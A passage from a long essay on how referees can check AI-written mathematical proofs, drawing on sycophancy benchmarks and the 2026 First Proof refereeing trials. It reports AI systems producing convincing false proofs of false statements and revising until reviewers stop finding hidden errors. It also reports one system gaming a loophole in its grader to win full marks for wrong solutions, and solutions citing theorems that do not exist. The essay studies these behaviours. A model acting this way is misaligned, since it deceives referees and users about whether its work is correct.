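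This supports only a limited conclusion. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave 94 mathematicians five arguments of different kinds and found a strong consensus on the typical ones. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that over 98 percent in that study agreed about each of three arguments, accepting two textbook proofs and rejecting an argument that relied on examples alone. The mathematicians were divided only on the unusual arguments, with 62 percent accepting a computer-assisted proof and 39 percent a purely visual one.

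These experiments suggest that experts mostly agree about ordinary proofs and plain mistakes, but disagree more about how much an author may leave out, a question that comes up constantly in research papers. A referee who accepts an omitted step in an AI-written proof is making the kind of judgement on which experts differ most.

### Why fluent text is a problem

A referee can read selectively without missing too many errors only if errors tend to occur where experts expect difficulty, or to leave signs in the writing that make the referee stop. Both assumptions seem reasonable for human authors, because people are more likely to make mistakes where the mathematics is hard, and it is difficult to write clearly about a step you don't understand.

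Language models can write clearly in either case. As Riehl remarked, "all of it looks good." If every page has the same tone and amount of detail, the referee can't use changes in either as a signal. Human authors who ask a model to polish a proof of their own may remove the same signal.

Readers may also infer too much from a familiar style. In a forum thread on Riehl's proposals, *Emily Riehl, proof validation of AI-generated math* (Blanchard, 2025), Matteo Capucci wrote that people trust human mathematics partly because they can relate to human thinking. They assume that text that looks like the product of a certain thought process really is. When a colleague sets up a problem correctly and chooses a sensible method, readers can fairly infer that the colleague can also do the routine parts, but that inference is less safe for a model.

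An example in Riehl's talk shows how this can fail. One of her students asked Google's model Gemini whether the orthogonal matrices form a subspace of the space of all square matrices. A matrix is orthogonal if its transpose, which swaps rows and columns, is also its inverse. A subspace must contain the zero matrix, the sum of any two of its members, and the product of any member with any number. Gemini defined both terms correctly but then wrote that the orthogonal matrices meet all three conditions, when they meet none. The zero matrix, for instance, has no inverse, so it isn't orthogonal.

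An expert would have thought only the definitions in this answer worth checking, since verifying the conditions is routine. But the example is weak evidence about research papers, because every mathematician knows that the answer is wrong and nobody would have accepted it. Riehl's talk also dates from November 2025 or earlier, and models have since produced proofs that specialists admire.

By contrast, her other example was a clearly written argument with a subtle error and a false conclusion. She called the error "the sort of optimistic mistake often made by human mathematicians". A referee who has seen many such mistakes would have some chance of looking in the right place.

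### What it costs if errors move

A simple calculation shows how much the share of errors a referee catches depends on where they are. An error here means a flaw that the author can't easily patch, which is roughly the standard graders used in the second First Proof trial, according to Scientific American. Suppose, for illustration, that a referee reads 30 percent of the steps closely, catches 80 percent of the errors there, and catches none elsewhere.

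A referee who catches 80 percent of the errors in the steps they read closely will catch 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent of all errors if 70 percent of them fall in those steps. If errors are instead spread evenly across the proof and the referee reads 30 percent of it closely, the same skill and effort will catch only 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 percent. If 60 percent of submissions to a journal are right and each wrong one contains a single error, this drop lowers the share of accepted papers that are right from 77 to 66 percent.

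To catch 56 percent of evenly spread errors, the referee would have to read 70 percent of the steps closely. If the time needed grows in proportion, a ten-hour job would take about 23 hours. But if a model is good at the famous difficulties and makes mistakes mainly in routine passages, perhaps only 10 percent of its errors would be in the key steps, and a referee who read only those steps closely would catch 8 percent of all the errors.

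The assumption that referees catch nothing in the steps they skim is unrealistic, but relaxing it makes little difference. If they catch a tenth of the errors in those steps, they catch 59 percent of all errors when errors concentrate in the key steps and 31 percent when they don't.

The number of errors in a wrong proof matters more, because a referee only has to find one fatal error to stop a paper. If a proof contains three fatal errors, spread evenly, and the referee has an independent 24 percent chance of catching each, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.76³, or 56 percent. This is the same as the chance of catching a single error in a human paper where errors concentrate in the key steps. So errors in unexpected places are less of a problem if wrong AI proofs tend to contain several errors. The worst case for a referee is a long proof that is correct except for one routine-looking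 line.

### Do human errors sit where experts look?

The 70 percent figure may be too favorable to human authors. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees pointed out that "the mistakes have to be hidden somewhere", because the author has looked for them and not found them. These mistakes may well be in steps the author treats as obvious, or in passages that resemble familiar arguments, as with Voevodsky's lemma.

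Careful authors may make selective reading less effective. Suppose an author's first drafts contain 100 errors, 70 in key steps and 30 elsewhere. The author knows where the difficulty lies and, before submitting, removes 90 percent of the errors in the key steps and half of the others. That leaves 7 errors in key steps and 15 elsewhere. Only 32 percent of the remaining errors are where the referee will look, so the referee catches about 25 percent of all remaining errors, almost the same share as if errors were spread evenly.

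These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate another possible reason selective reading has worked tolerably well. It may not be very good at catching the errors that careful people leave behind, but journals could tolerate this because the author had already removed 78 of the 100. If that is right, losing the author's own checking is a bigger problem for AI-written proofs than any change in where the errors are.

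Greiffenhagen's interviews are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. His interviewees said that referees rarely find a mistake that destroys a result, which could mean either that there are few such mistakes or that referees miss them. One thought that authors find errors in their own papers more often than anybody else does. Another had withdrawn a paper from *Inventiones Mathematicae*, a leading journal, when he read the galley proofs and found a serious mistake that the referee had missed. Somebody else proved the result two years later.

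### What still works on an AI-written proof

Some errors in AI-written proofs are also likely to be where an expert would look. If known methods can't prove a theorem, a purported proof that uses only those methods must contain a false step. A referee who knows the obstacle can find that step by checking how the argument gets past it, however smoothly the model has written the proof. The false step may be in an innocent-looking lemma, but then the lemma will be stronger than the known methods can prove, and an expert has a fair chance of noticing that.

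This works best for famous problems, because experts have already thought about where the difficulty lies. It helps less with a technical lemma that nobody has tried to prove, or with a proof that takes an unexpected route. The unit distance conjecture is about points in the plane, but the model disproved it with algebraic number theory. An expert on the problem could have known exactly where earlier attempts had failed and still been unable to pick out the key steps of that argument.

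Testing a statement on examples also works whoever wrote the proof, because it checks whether the statement is true. Weber's participants did this by trying statements on small numbers. A false lemma in an AI-written proof will often fail such a test within minutes, however well it reads. Examples help less in areas such as topology, as one participant remarked.

Riehl's two examples can't show whether AI errors fall in different places from human ones, and the reading experiments did not address the question. Researchers could test this directly by asking experts to mark the steps they would check in a mixed set of human and AI-written proofs, without being told which proofs were wrong. They could then count how many of the known errors in each group fell in the marked steps. The human proofs would have to include errors found only after publication, since a sample of errors that referees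 had caught would make selective reading look better than it is.

Until somebody has measured this, a referee can hedge by closely reading a random sample of the ordinary steps as well as the key ones. If the referee in the same illustration adds a fifth of the remaining steps, the share of the proof read closely rises from 30 to 44 percent, which is about 50 percent more work. The share of errors caught rises only from 56 to 61 percent if errors concentrate in the key steps, but from 24 to 35 percent if they are spread evenly. A serious error in a randomly chosen step would also give the referee reason to doubt the steps he or she had planned to accept.

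## Asking the author about a gap

A referee who has read a step closely and still can't follow it has to decide whether to report it to the editor as an error or a gap. The referee needs evidence to call it an error, such as a counterexample or a conflict with a known theorem, but only has to admit to being stuck to call it a gap. Referees report many more gaps than errors partly for this reason, and partly because authors have usually removed the errors they could see before submitting.

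One mathematician told Greiffenhagen that "the natural type of mistake is a gap", a spot where "a miracle happens" between line three and line four. The referee understands everything before and after, but nothing on the page shows how line four follows from line three.

The referee often can't tell how serious a gap is. The author may have left out a routine calculation, relied on something every specialist knows, or never noticed that the step needed an argument. In one report in Greiffenhagen's collection, the referee mentions a gap and adds, "I don't know how serious it is". In another, the referee asks for a missing argument and warns that a main result depends on it. Sometimes the referee was confused. One wrote in the second round that they weren't sure why they had objected to a proof that now seemed straightforward.

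When a referee finds a gap, asking the author about it takes a few lines and passes the work of filling it to the person who should be able to do it fastest. Very often the author writes out more detail and the referee is satisfied. Occasionally the author tries to, finds that the argument isn't there, and withdraws the paper.

### Katz's questions to Wiles

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Nick Katz, a Princeton colleague, was one of the referees. According to Nautilus, Katz and the French mathematician Luc Illusie spent two months checking every logical step in the section assigned to Katz. Whenever they couldn't follow the reasoning, Katz emailed Wiles, who sent back a fix. Greiffenhagen, citing Simon Singh's book on the proof, describes the emails as daily.

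In late August, one of the answers didn't satisfy them. Wiles rechecked the step and at first expected an easy repair, but the flaw was fundamental. Katz had missed it when he attended Wiles's lecture course on the proof. Wiles found a way round it in September 1994, and the corrected proof appeared in 1995.

Katz found the flaw because Wiles couldn't satisfactorily explain a step, not by spotting a false statement. Wiles had answered the earlier questions easily, so this failure stood out. Wiles could also see how much of the proof depended on the step, and he cared enough to spend another year on it. Few referees will spend two months on a paper, but the exchange works the same way on a smaller scale.

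### Repairs and stand-offs

Repairing a gap can cause problems elsewhere in the proof. If the author can only save a lemma by adding an assumption, every later use of the lemma has to satisfy that assumption too. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that authors who fill a gap often end up with "changes everywhere". The referee then has to reread passages they had already accepted.

Referees lose patience with this after two or three rounds. One warned that another careless revision would be "my last round with this paper". An editor told another referee that the rule was "three strikes and the author's out" if, after so much work, the referee still couldn't tell whether the result was true.

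Sometimes neither side can convince the other. One interviewee had spent several weeks checking a paper with a colleague. Neither of them believed it, but they couldn't find a mistake, and the matter was still open when Greiffenhagen did the interview. Another editor asked several people for quick opinions on a paper and got no replies. He eventually learned at a party that this was because specialists doubted the result but hadn't found anything wrong with it. An editor can end a stand-off by rejecting the paper, but this doesn't settle whether the author has a proof.

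### Passing the question to a model

Suppose the referee asks about a step in an AI-written proof that nobody has understood. The submitter passes the question to a model and gets an answer within minutes. The answer may be a valid argument, a rewritten proof, or a plausible but false justification.

This example of the difference uses a simpler step than a referee would normally ask about. A proof takes a sequence of continuous functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that converges at every point to a function f, and then treats f as continuous. The referee asks why f is continuous.

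The model's reply might cite an earlier lemma to show that the largest distance between the functions and f on the interval shrinks to zero. A standard theorem then implies that f is continuous. If the lemma does establish this convergence, the gap is filled, and the referee can confirm it in a few minutes.

Alternatively, the model might switch to a different sequence and return a new version with ten pages changed. The gap may be gone, but the referee hasn't read this new proof. Software can show which words have changed, but the referee still has to work out whether the new version applies an unchanged lemma to something it doesn't cover.

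Or the model might write that the limit f is continuous because continuous functions on a closed interval are bounded, so their limit cannot jump. The first claim is a theorem, but the conclusion is false. The functions x, x², x³, … are all continuous and bounded on [0, 1], but their limit is 0 everywhere except at 1, where it is 1.

Any mathematician would recognize that last reply as false, but in a research paper the false reason may involve objects that only a handful of people have worked with. To judge the reply, somebody has to check each claim in it and confirm that it applies to the case at hand, or find a counterexample. A submitter who understands the proof can do this before replying, but one who doesn't can only forward the text and leave all the checking to the referee.

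Human authors also send bad replies. How much the change matters therefore depends on how often models defend a step that is false.

### When the statement is false

Several groups have tested something close to this by asking models to prove false statements. They call the tendency to go along with a user's mistake sycophancy.

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, altered problems from 2025 mathematics competitions so that they were false but plausible. GPT-5, the best of the ten models they tested, produced a "proof" 29 percent of the time. On the problems that called for a proof, the rate was 22 percent when it could solve the original problem and 48 percent when it couldn't. If refereeing is similar, a model's replies are least reliable when the mathematics is hard for it, which is probably when the referee most needs a good answer.

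One of their experiments resembles a referee's follow-up question. They asked a model to propose a theorem, replaced its answer with a false theorem, and asked it to prove that theorem as if it were its own. The rate of false proofs rose by up to 15.6 percentage points compared with the ordinary test.

Newer models vary widely in how they handle false statements. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test that uses statements drawn from the abstracts of recent research papers and altered to be false. A model passes if it flags the problem or reports that it can't give a proof. GPT-5.5 passed 72 percent of the time, its predecessor GPT-5.4 38 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5 percent. Claude had answered 58 percent of a separate set of research-level questions correctly, so a model that is good at mathematics may still fail to flag a false statement.

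These rates give a rough idea of what a reply is worth. Suppose a referee thinks a questioned step has a 90 percent chance of being true. Suppose also that the model always produces a good-looking justification when the step is true, and produces one for a share f of false steps. After seeing such a justification, the referee should put the chance that the step is true at

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1f).

For a careful author who would defend only one false step in 20 (an invented figure), this comes to 99.4 percent. With the benchmark's failure rates as f, it comes to 97 percent for GPT-5.5 and stays at about 90 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. In the last case, the referee learns almost nothing from getting a reply and can learn more only by checking what it says.

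The calculation assumes that the referee can't recognise a bad justification, which is too pessimistic. A test on whole theorems is also only a rough guide to how models perform on single steps, and *Beyond Benchmarks* acknowledges that its platform doesn't test how they handle follow-up questions.

Referees are sometimes wrong, and a model can also give in to them too easily. In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained a small model to resist false statements. Its score on a set containing only false statements rose from 40 to 87 percent. On a balanced set, the trained model rejected about 79 percent of the false statements, but it also rejected 51.5 percent of the true ones, up from 38.5 percent before training. If one questioned step in ten is false, a rejection from this model raises the chance that the step is false from 10 to only about 15 percent. An author who conceded this readily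 would keep rewriting sound proofs. A larger model may well do better, but showing that would require a test that includes true statements.

The submitter can reduce the risk of a false proof a little by telling the model to check whether a problem is correct before solving it. When Petrov and colleagues did this, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs fell by 34 percentage points. Asking models to state their confidence was less useful. When the researchers had two models answer each question 16 times and picked the answer with the highest stated confidence, the results did not improve much.

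### Revising until the criticism stops

A basic model that is stuck on an unsolved problem tends to evade it or make something up. Developers therefore have other models check its work and push it to try again, as Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* explains. A proof from such a system has been through many rounds of something like refereeing before it reaches a journal.

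Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician divides a project among several agents, which are models with separate tasks, and a report is finished only when every reviewer agent has approved it. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026), in *AI co-mathematician*, describe a problem they call reviewer-pleasing bias. An agent that can't fix a flaw still has to satisfy the reviewers, so it may keep revising until they can no longer find the error, even though it is still there. They say this is relatively rare, but that people find the resulting arguments hard to untangle too.

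The same could happen to a human referee who sends objections back to a model round after round. Referees normally expect each revision to improve a paper. With a model, the first version might be the easiest to judge because its flaw is still visible, and the version that finally satisfies the referee might only hide the flaw better.

Zheng and colleagues also describe the opposite outcome, which users call a "death spiral". The agents never agree, the revisions and rejections continue, and the reasoning often gets worse. A human author eventually gets tired or embarrassed and stops, but a model will keep producing revisions, so the submitter or the editor has to set a limit.

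False agreement may be much more common in other systems. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier system that revised its answers to competition problems in response to a grader, another copy of the same model. On 28 of 30 hard problems, it produced a solution that the grader gave full marks five times in a row, yet most of these solutions were completely wrong. This is an extreme case, because the system had found a loophole in the grader's instructions. But Dang and colleagues also identify a more general difficulty. A grader that can't solve the problem itself may notice a gap without being able to tell whether it is a slip or a fatal error, and so may a human referee.

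Their system tests the missing step separately from the proof. It writes the step and its negation as standalone claims and gives both to fresh copies of the model that haven't seen the surrounding argument. In the earlier example, one copy would try to prove that a limit of continuous functions is always continuous, and another would try to refute it. The second should soon find the counterexample x, x², x³, and so on. With this and other changes, Claude Opus 4.6's score on the hard problems rose from 24 percent for a single attempt to 86 percent for the whole system, though both scores came from an automatic grader.

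A submitter could do the same with a referee's question, instead of asking the model to defend its proof. If somebody can formalize the claim, a proof assistant could settle it. But the submitter needs some understanding of the proof to state the claim with the right assumptions. If the original step relied on a bound from an earlier lemma and the submitter leaves the bound out, the model will refute a claim that the proof never needed.

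A different model could also judge the reply. *Beyond Benchmarks* compared human and model grades for solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Claude Opus 4.6's solutions scored 47 percent after human review. GPT-5.4 gave them the same score, but Claude gave them 59 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 66 percent. A second model may therefore be a useful filter, but the submitter has to know which one to trust, and competition problems are easier to grade than research papers.

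### What an author's explanation adds

Models readily explain their own proofs, and some of the explanations are good. Human graders in the Olympiad test found GPT-5.4's proofs consistently easier to follow than those of other models. If the referee can check every line of a reply, it doesn't matter that the submitter couldn't have written it.

Who wrote the reply matters more when the referee checks only part of it. A human author who says "this follows from Lemma 2" has normally tried to find a flaw in that step already, knows where else in the paper it is used, and has a reputation to lose. So the author's confidence in the step gives the referee some evidence that it is correct, in addition to the argument in the reply.

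A model in a new conversation has only the text the submitter gives it. If it explains why the proof uses a certain lemma, it is interpreting a finished document, as another mathematician would. Keeping the original conversation open helps, because the model can then draw on earlier drafts and calculations. But in Petrov and colleagues' experiment with the swapped theorems, models often "proved" a statement they had never proposed. This suggests that a model can defend a claim as its own without having done any of the checking a referee would expect of an author, though the experiment didn't test whether models describe their own reasoning accurately.

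Human authors don't always remember how they found a proof either, and published papers usually leave out the false starts. A referee can do without that history, and mainly needs the author's reply about a false step to differ from the reply about a correct one, as it did with Wiles. On the evidence so far, this difference is much more reliable in some models than in others.

### Working without the author

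Human authors can also be hard to question, because they may take months to answer, lose interest in the problem, or die. A model answers at once, and the referee can ask it to explain the same step as often as necessary, in one line or in three pages with examples. This can help a referee work out the step independently, and a referee who does so doesn't need to trust the model.

Saved records could partly replace an author's memory. The AI co-mathematician keeps its failed attempts and a history of each document. It also adds margin notes on where claims came from and highlights passages where the reviewing process stalled. A referee with access to these records could see whether a doubtful step had already caused trouble, though somebody would have to read through them.

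The mathematician Marc Lackenby used such a record to solve a problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open questions in group theory. The system gave him a proof that it had marked as incorrect because a reviewer agent had found a flaw. Lackenby thought the proof's strategy was very clever, read the objection, and realised he knew how to fill the gap. This reversed the usual roles of person and machine. The system then wrote up a complete proof, which he revised and generalised. He thought the system worked best for users who know the area.

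Mathematicians have also rescued work whose author they could no longer ask. In 1831, Siméon Denis Poisson reported to the Paris Academy that he couldn't follow Évariste Galois's paper about which equations can be solved by formulas involving roots. Galois died the next year, aged 20. Joseph Liouville later worked through the manuscript and published it in 1846. Srinivasa Ramanujan died in 1920, leaving notebooks of thousands of results with hardly any proofs. Other mathematicians spent much of the century proving them and found that nearly all of them were correct.

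So a proof can survive without an author to answer questions, but in both cases it took years of expert work. People were willing to do that work on Ramanujan's notebooks partly because he had an extraordinary track record, but few will do it for a technical lemma in an AI-written paper.

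## What happened when experts refereed AI proofs

First Proof, the project behind the June 2026 grading meeting at Harvard, is the closest test so far of journal refereeing on AI-written proofs. The mathematicians who run it set problems that a colleague has solved but not published, so an AI system can't find the proof online. They have run three batches of ten problems, in February, June and October 2026, and experts formally graded the solutions to only the last two.

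### February: ten problems and no referees

In *First Proof* (2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten questions from their own research. They had answered each one with a proof of roughly five pages or less, and kept the answers encrypted until 13 February so that anyone could try the questions first. Most of the questions were lemmas from larger projects, and many were too small to publish alone. The group set no formal grading scheme, explaining that such a question can have several correct proofs and that for now only a human expert can assess a new one.

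Nobody had the job of reading the proofs that came in. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, some were nearly impossible to vet. It was also hard to tell what a model had done alone from what a mathematician had coached it to do.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems. The company acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that at least six of the proofs had a high chance of being correct, based on feedback from experts. Mathematicians then found possible holes in at least one of the six, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, and OpenAI had to reassess it. The company had claimed only a high chance of correctness, so it hadn't overstated its case by much, but someone reading the list in mid-February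 could not have told the doubtful proof from the others.

### June: the design

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the June batch, which the organisers ran much more like a journal. Contributors supplied problems with a known proof of at most eight pages. An expert refereed each human solution beforehand, and some authors revised theirs as a result. Contributors also tried the problems on several leading models, with a 30-minute limit. The organisers chose ten problems, from about 20 candidates according to Gilbert's *First Proof, Second Proof*, and none of those models had solved any of the ten.

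The organisers then ran four AI systems themselves so that nobody could coach the systems. Each system had one attempt at each problem, 24 hours for the whole set, and at most 12 pages per solution. OpenAI's entry was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The others were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and combine the results. ProofCouncil came from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich, the Moonshot Harness from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. ProofCouncil and Moonshot mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro, and Momus mainly used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

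Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. They read the solutions under random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, without knowing which system had written which. Two or three of them reported on each solution. The organisers asked them to give most weight to correctness and also to comment on novelty, exposition and citations. They could choose from four grades:

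- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining disagreement is about style.
- **Minor revisions:** there are a few errors that are easy to correct.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but fixing a flaw in it would take significant effort.
- **Reject:** the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The organisers, acting as an editorial board, then made a single decision on each solution. Nature described this as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

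### June: the grades

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

The top two grades counted as a pass. ProofCouncil passed six problems and submitted nothing on Problem 6, because errors in OpenAI's service continued past the harness's time limit. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Moonshot both got the top grade on that problem, so Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would plausibly have done so too. That is probably why some accounts credit ProofCouncil with seven passes. The Momus team reported that at least four calls showed signs of a fault that corrupted its runs.

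Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The best solutions to two others needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, which was in metric geometry.

Overall, 17 of the 39 solutions (44 percent) passed, compared with the 60 percent assumed in the earlier illustration. A journal wouldn't receive this mix, since it includes output from a malfunctioning system and several solutions explicitly presented as incomplete. But someone who submitted everything these systems produced would probably have sent referees more bad proofs than good ones.

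One of the best solutions was to Problem 5, which asked whether a certain random process, described by a stochastic partial differential equation, can have more than one long-run equilibrium. The human proof took four to five weeks and needed people with different kinds of expertise. ProofCouncil found a different argument that gave a somewhat stronger intermediate result, and all three referees called it essentially flawless. Presumably no person had understood this proof before the referees read it, so an AI-written proof can pass expert refereeing without an author who vouches for it.

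### Most of the trouble was at the hard steps

The referees repeatedly complained that the solutions treated routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the most difficult steps. If an AI-written proof is vague or wrong at the key step, an expert who knows which step that is will probably find the problem even when reading selectively.

Problem 3 is a good example. Several people have non-negative weights that add up to 1, and each person is selected independently with probability p. For which p do the selected people have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights? Three equal weights rule out p = 0.4, because the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two of the three people are selected, which happens with probability 0.352. Examples like this rule out every p above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1.

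The hard part is the range of p up to 1/3, where the answer is still not fully known. The human authors proved that the inequality holds for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/k and, apparently for the first time, for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. All three referees passed this partial answer.

Moonshot and ChatGPT each relied on two lemmas that don't seem to appear in the papers they cited for them. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of Moonshot's lemmas. They also noticed that a slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is still open. This gave specialists a reason to distrust a proof that otherwise appeared correct.

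On Problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was practically the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. According to the editors' summaries, eight of the 22 failed solutions used a citation or an appeal to a known result in place of an argument the proof needed.

False citations are a problem for referees who check only parts of a proof, because a citation normally means that somebody else has already checked the result, which makes it an obvious place to save time. Some of the false citations were also hard to spot. On Problem 5, ChatGPT cited a theorem as if its conclusion held at every starting point, when it holds only at almost every one, meaning that there may be exceptions with total probability zero. ChatGPT called this the key point in its solution. The editors thought that a non-expert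 would struggle to isolate the error.

Although human authors also misquote theorems, a referee with an AI-written proof should probably start by looking up any result cited at the key step, to check that it exists and that its assumptions hold.

The outlines were not always reliable either. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1 was correct, but one referee found its description of its strategy "at best misleading". The proof did not depend on that description, so the verdict was unaffected. But a misleading outline could still lead a referee who starts with it to focus on the wrong steps.

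The reports can include only the errors that referees noticed. If the solutions also contained mistakes in passages that every referee accepted, the reports would omit them and make errors seem more concentrated at the hard steps than they are.

### Correct proofs that a journal might have refused

The referees flagged missing or incorrect references in at least 23 of the 39 solutions. The worst case was Problem 2, a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had answered in a recent paper. ProofCouncil's solution adapted parts of that paper line by line, including the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. Moonshot's solution also reused the labels and cited two older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's. One referee, evidently Schwartz himself, called it "pretty shocking that mine is not" cited.

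The editors thought that ProofCouncil's omission would probably have led a journal to reject the paper immediately. The paper passed with minor revisions because the organisers had told referees not to rate a correct and comprehensible solution below that, however poor its writing or citations. The referees agreed that Moonshot's solution to Problem 7 was correct but fell short of publication standards, and it also passed. So the June pass rate mainly measures how often the mathematics was right, or nearly right, and a journal would have accepted fewer of these solutions as they stood.

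Bad writing also made correctness harder to judge. One referee gave Moonshot's solution to Problem 6 the top grade but found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line", because the technical arguments were interleaved and unmotivated. Another said ChatGPT's solution to the same problem followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

### Did the referees agree?

The referees nearly always agreed on whether a solution should pass. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a paper about a different AI system, lists every referee's recommendation. According to that list, referees split between pass and fail on only one of the 39 solutions, Moonshot's on Problem 7, where two wanted minor revisions and one wanted major revisions.

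This is reassuring, although many of the decisions were easy. Some solutions were explicitly incomplete, and two were attempts to prove the opposite of the truth. The referees were also in the same building. The organisers told them to make their own judgements but let them ask each other to clarify mathematical points.

The referees agreed less about what was wrong with the solutions that passed. In nine of the 17, at least one referee flagged a mathematical error or gap that needed correcting, but in eight of those nine, another referee flagged none. If a journal had picked one of these referees at random for each of the nine, it would have learned of the flaw in only about half the cases.

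Most of these flaws were small, and a few may hardly have been flaws. For one of the nine, the editors wrote in their summary that the solution contained no technical errors. But a mathematics paper usually has a single referee, and even here, where the experts knew they were reading a machine's work, one report often left out something that another included.

The editors also had to use their own judgement. On Problem 7, the solutions by ChatGPT and Momus received the same three recommendations: essentially flawless, minor revisions for citations, and minor revisions for mathematics. The editors rated ChatGPT's solution essentially flawless but asked for minor revisions to Momus's.

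### Who would make the corrections?

Some referees asked where minor revisions end and major ones begin. The organisers told them to imagine that a mathematician who knew the area would fix the error. If the referee was confident enough not to need to see the correction, the solution needed only minor revisions.

In a journal, that mathematician is usually the author. The June solutions had no author, so the grade measured how easily a hypothetical expert could repair them. Someone who submits an AI-written proof without understanding it can't be that expert. If they ask a model to make the correction, the referee will want to read the result, and under the organisers' test, a revision the referee needs to read is major. So a proof graded "minor revisions" would make less work for a journal if a mathematician had adopted it than if nobody had understood it.

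The larger gaps took a lot of expert time. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 depends on a supposed fact for which it cites two papers, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time on ways to prove it. Two recommended major revisions and one recommended rejection, and the editors rejected the solution. A referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and perhaps a week to rewrite ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 10.

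The referee could have asked a human author how the missing fact follows. In June the referees had to answer their own questions, including small ones. Moonshot's solution to Problem 7 uses "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees assumed that it meant the condition in the problem statement, and under that reading the argument is correct. A step in its solution to Problem 2 was unclear until somebody realised that it follows from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks.

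These readings were sensible, but a referee who has to guess what a proof means will tend to choose a meaning that makes the proof correct, and can't ask an author whether the guess was right.

### What the referees had that a journal referee lacks

Some of the referees' comments compare the AI solutions with the human one, so at least some referees knew the human solution. That gave them a considerable advantage over a journal referee, who usually doesn't know for certain whether a new theorem is true. On Problem 1, Momus tried to prove that a certain kind of structure doesn't exist. The human solution constructs one, so anyone who had read it knew the proof was wrong before looking for the bad step.

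The human solution also helps referees see which part of a problem is hard. On Problem 4, a referee could say that ProofCouncil had found some of the author's ideas but not the most novel one. Without that solution, the referee would have had to work out which idea was missing. The solution is less helpful when a model takes a different approach, as ProofCouncil did on Problem 5, though all three referees were able to follow the new argument.

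Abouzaid and colleagues don't report how many hours the referees spent, but the timetable gives a rough limit. The paper lists 100 recommendations, or 3.3 for each of the 30 referees. If they did all the reading in two eight-hour days, they had just under five hours for each report. For a solution of the maximum 12 pages, that is about 24 minutes a page, a little less than the half hour a journal referee spends on each page of a typical paper.

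The June referees could also reuse some of their work, because several solutions to a problem often followed the same approach. At least one referee copied a paragraph about missing citations from one report into another. Knowing that every solution came from a machine may have made the referees more suspicious than they would be of a colleague's paper.

### October: a penalty for wrong proofs

In June, a system lost nothing by submitting a hopeless proof, because a rejected proof and a blank both counted as not passing. First Proof changed this for October. Referees scored correctness on a scale from −1 to 1, a blank scored 0, and a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5.

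If a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, the earlier rule for authors implies that a system should submit a proof only if its chance of being right is above 50 percent. This threshold is much lower than the 90 percent for the cautious author in that example.

The announcement by First Proof (2026) says the aim was to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. It doesn't mention the referees' workload, but the rule in effect penalizes systems for taking up referees' time with wrong proofs. Each wrong proof occupies two or three experts, who may need longer to find a well-hidden error than to confirm a clear proof.

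First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems, which had one attempt at problems with known proofs of up to 12 pages. Thirty referees met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October and scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

| System | Main model | Submitted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 |
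| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 |

Every problem was solved correctly by at least one system, if citations and writing are ignored. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36.

Siege, which Anthropic supplied, was the only system to decline any problems. It declined five of the ten and was right on three of the five it answered. ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra answered every problem and each got a higher proportion right, so declining didn't make Siege's remaining answers unusually reliable. However, five answers are very few, and Siege may have been right to decline the other problems. Declining them also saved referees from writing at least ten reports.

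Humanize, the only system built on a model that anyone can download, submitted ten solutions, all with major errors. Each solution had two or three referees, so the ten required 20 to 30 expert reports despite the penalty.

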